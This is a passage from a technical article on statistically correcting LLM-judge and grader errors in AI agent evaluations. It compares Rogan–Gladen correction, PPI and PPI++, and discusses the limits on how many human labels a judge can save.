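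The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Fiedler measures this with Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. The correction divides by J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts contain no information. J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's. Using separate error rates for each model removed the confident mistake, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

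In mathematics the two models were practically tied, and the small difference between their J values could have been due to chance. Yet correcting both scores with shared error rates put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. A clear difference in J is a good reason not to share error rates, but sharing them can also mislead when there is no clear difference.

### How much wider the interval gets

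The correction treats the error rates as known, but in practice they are estimates from a limited number of labels. The squared standard error of the corrected score is approximately:

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / J²

Here p is the observed rate over n runs, θ is the corrected rate, and Se and Sp are sensitivity and specificity. Human reviewers failed m₀ of the labelled runs and passed m₁. Grading more runs shrinks only the first term, while shrinking the other two requires more human labels. Dividing by J² magnifies all three terms.

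Suppose the grader judges 2,000 runs by each of the two agents above, and people label another 200 runs by each agent, 100 of them good and 100 bad.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected score | 64.7% | 57.1% |
| 95% margin if the error rates were known exactly | ±2.5 points | ±3.1 points |
| 95% margin with estimated error rates | ±5.4 points | ±7.4 points |

The agents differ by 7.6 points, with a margin of error of 9.2, so even 400 labels are too few to establish that A is better. The interval would exclude zero with about 335 labels per agent.

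Grading more runs doesn't remove the need for labels. Lee and colleagues calculate that, for a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 and a raw score of 30%, an interval less than 10 points wide requires about 200 labels, however many runs the judge grades. They also show that labelling unequal numbers of good and bad runs can narrow the interval. For agent A, labelling about twice as many good runs as bad ones would lower the standard error from 2.8 to 2.6 points.

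### When the formula breaks down

When J is close to zero, the formula divides by a tiny number, so a small error in the labels can move the result by tens of percentage points. The formula can also return a negative rate. A grader that wrongly flags 5% of acceptable runs should flag about 5% of all runs even when none contain violations, so an observed rate of 4% produces a corrected rate below zero.

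*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to estimate how often different reviewers of a scientific paper raise similar points, then corrected the estimates for the judge's errors. On 164 labelled pairs, the judge had a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%, so its false-match rate was 3.2%. The researchers set the corrected rate to zero whenever the observed rate was below 3.2%. But that figure comes from three errors on 94 non-matching pairs, and the judge's real false-match rate could be anywhere from 0.7% to 9%. An observed rate of 5% could therefore mean a true rate anywhere from zero to 5%. The researchers sensibly allow for this uncertainty by resampling the error rates when they calculate their intervals.

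The problem is worst for rare violations. According to *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), if one item in a thousand breaks the rules, a false alarm rate of 0.1% nearly doubles the measured violation rate. A developer would need a very large number of labels to tell a false alarm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.2%.

*Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which searches police crash reports for documented pregnancies, avoids this by applying the correction only to reports that an earlier filter selected, 78% of which are real cases. A safety evaluator could do the same with agent runs, but the result would leave out violations the filter missed.

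This kind of correction cannot help if the grader flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of LLM judges for agents that handle customer transactions, describes one batch in which the judge reported no defects. Where the judge flagged defects, a reported rate of 10% implied a true rate of 29% to 56%. The paper treats this range as a rough illustration because it estimated the judge's sensitivity by counting types of defect rather than turns in a conversation.

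### Adding the average difference

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't need separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. It measures the grader's average error on a random labelled sample and applies it to the score, counting a pass as 1 and a fail as 0:

corrected score = grader's average over all runs + average of (human − grader) on labelled runs

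Suppose a grader passes 60% of 2,000 runs. People label another 200 runs by the same agent, and the grader judges those too. The grader wrongly passes 18 of the 200 (9%) and wrongly fails 8 (4%). The human pass rate minus the grader's is (8 − 18) / 200, or −5 percentage points, so the corrected score is 55%.

Both samples contribute to the standard error. The grader's average over 2,000 runs contributes 0.6 × 0.4 / 2,000, or 0.00012. The differences between human and grader have a variance of 0.13 − 0.05², or 0.1275, which contributes 0.00064 when divided by 200. The standard error is the square root of the sum, or 2.8 points. The 200 labels alone would also give about 55%, but with a standard error of 3.5 points. Reaching 2.8 points without the grader would take about 330 labels, so using the grader saves roughly 130.

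A refinement called PPI++ gives the grader's verdicts a weight that depends on how closely they follow the human ones. A useless grader gets a weight near zero, so the estimate relies on the human labels alone. In this example the best weight is about 0.68, which lowers the standard error to 2.5 points. Reaching that precision with human labels alone would take about 400 labels instead of 200.

The Rogan–Gladen formula also gives 55% here, but its standard error is 3.5 points, no better than ignoring the grader. It uses the labels only to estimate the error rates and does not use how many of the labelled runs were good. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that PPI is more precise than Rogan–Gladen in large samples for every imperfect grader that is better than chance.

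PPI depends more than Rogan–Gladen on where the labels come from. If the 200 labels came from easier tasks, on which the agent succeeds 80% of the time, the average difference would be +1.8 points with the same sensitivity and specificity. PPI would then report 61.8% instead of 55%, while Rogan–Gladen would still give 55%. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen for this reason, since developers often reuse old labels on new runs. But it has this advantage only if the grader's error rates are the same on both sets of tasks, an assumption that failed in Fiedler's biology comparison. When developers have the resources, labeling a new random sample of each agent's runs and using PPI++ is safer.

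Even then, PPI++ doesn't fully correct for a very poor judge. In the biology comparison, it correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated the lead at 14.9 points. The true lead was 4.8 points, which fell outside the 95% interval of 5.9 to 23.7.

The usual intervals also assume that earlier verdicts didn't influence which runs people labelled. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) cites newer variants for developers who choose the next runs to label based on the results so far.

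### What the corrections did on real comparisons

Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between the answers of two anonymous models, has enough human votes to test these methods. Researchers can hide most of the votes, use the rest to correct a judge's scores, and compare the corrected scores with the full vote count.

Lee and colleagues applied the Rogan–Gladen correction to the win rates of six models, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and 10% of the votes as labels. All six raw win rates were biased, and the correction brought the average bias close to zero. The corrected 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of 100 random splits, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

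They also tested whether seven judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, were worth using, and none gave a more precise result than the same number of human labels alone. If a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85% for this correction to beat human labels, even with unlimited graded answers. On the AlpacaEval benchmark, however, GPT-4.1-mini was good enough to be worth using.

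Chen and colleagues compared several methods on contests between Claude Opus 4 and three other models. They used two judges and only 41 to 49 labels per contest, and built 90% intervals, which should contain the true win rate 90% of the time.

| Method | Average width of the interval | How often it contained the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge verdicts | Too narrow to trust | From 0% to nearly 100% |
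| Rogan–Gladen | 76 to 96 points | 100% |
| PPI | 35 to 44 points | Slightly above 90% |
| PPI++ | 27 to 30 points | About 90% |

PPI++ clearly did best of the four. But a simple interval from the 41 to 49 human labels alone would be about 23 to 26 points wide, so using the judges doesn't seem to have reduced the number of human labels needed. J was only 0.14 to 0.46 in these contests, too low for the judges' verdicts to add much.

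Correction matters even when a judge agrees closely with people. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated tests of whether two conditions differ. When there is no real difference, the tests should report one only 5% of the time. With uncorrected verdicts from a biased judge that had a kappa of 0.81 with people, they reported one about 37% of the time. For ratings on a scale, the risk of a false difference was greatest when agreement was high, probably because a consistent judge makes a small bias look statistically significant.

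A bias can also hide a real improvement. In one of Arawjo's constructed examples, a new prompt raises the true quality of written feedback by 1.5 points out of 25 but makes the feedback shorter, and the judge gives longer text higher scores. The raw scores change by only −0.08 points. With 15 human labels per condition, PPI estimates an improvement of 1.43 points, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32.

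Arawjo recommends collecting human labels on at least 30 randomly chosen examples per condition, and using a separate set of labels to adjust the judge's prompt, because a developer who tunes the prompt on the same labels will underestimate the judge's errors. Arawjo also suggests checking the squared correlation between the judge's scores and the human ones. At 0.4, each human label used with the judge is worth about one and a half labels used without it. Below 0.2, the judge is hardly worth using.

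### Why a judge may save only half of the labels

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove a limit on these savings. They make four assumptions:

- Human and judge verdicts are both pass or fail.
- People label a random sample of runs.
- The method is correct on average and doesn't model which individual tasks are hard to judge.
- The judge agrees with people at least half of the time, but no more often than the agent succeeds.

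The last assumption describes a new model that is at least as good at its task as the available judges are at grading it.

The proof has two steps. A standard result in statistics, the Cramér–Rao bound, sets a minimum variance for any estimate that is correct on average. Dorner and colleagues show that PPI with the best weight reaches this minimum, so no other method can do better under these assumptions. With PPI, each human label is worth at most 1 / (1 − ρ²) human labels used without the judge, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. They then show that ρ² is at most one half if the judge agrees with people no more often than the agent succeeds, so each label is worth at most two.

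Suppose an agent succeeds in 900 of 1,000 runs, and the judge's verdicts match the human labels on 900. The judge then makes 100 errors, as many as there are failed runs. In the most useful case, it catches all 100 failures but also fails 100 good runs, so only half of its fail verdicts are right. Here ρ² is 0.44, and each human label is as informative as 1.8 labels used without the judge. A judge that passed every run would also match the human labels on 900 runs, but it would not reduce the number of labels needed.

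The actual savings are often smaller. Dorner and colleagues tested judges on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, by grading models against the judge's answers. Each correct label used with a judge was worth fewer than two labels used alone, except when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. With GPT-4 as the judge on MT-Bench, a benchmark of chatbot answers, a label's value came close to two for some models but never reached it. Letting a judge report a probability instead of a firm verdict helped a little, but the value stayed below two when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5.

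### Which graders escape the limit

The limit of two doesn't apply to a judge that makes fewer mistakes than the agent. If the judge makes half as many, the limit rises to four. A judge may make fewer mistakes because it is more capable, or because checking the work is easier than doing it. For example, an agent may need many steps to find the right setting in an unfamiliar program, while a script can read the final value directly.

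Even where the limit of two doesn't apply, the saving can be less than twofold. In AgentRewardBench, the study of graders for web agents, the official rules and the GPT-4o judge each agreed with experts on about 85% of runs, while the agents succeeded in only 27%, so the limit doesn't apply. The published counts still imply that with the rules, each label would be worth only 1.6 labels used without a grader, and with the judge, 1.8. The judge from CUA-Universe, which agreed very closely with annotators on runs from its developers' own pipeline, would make each label worth roughly eight.

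Execution-based checks can lose their advantage as agents improve. In the earlier illustration based on SWE-bench, the tests for 82 of 500 tasks reject every correct patch, and the tests make no other errors. The table shows how much the same tests would add to human labels for two agents, assuming an unlimited supply of similar tasks.

| | Weaker agent | Stronger agent |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 40% | 95% |
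| Share of verdicts that are right | 93% | 84% |
| Value of each human label | 4.1 labels | 1.25 labels |

Using the tests greatly reduces the number of patches people have to label for the weaker agent. When the stronger agent's patches fail the tests, the verdict is mostly wrong, so people would have to label almost as many of its patches as they would without the tests. Repairing the faulty tests would probably be a better use of their time.
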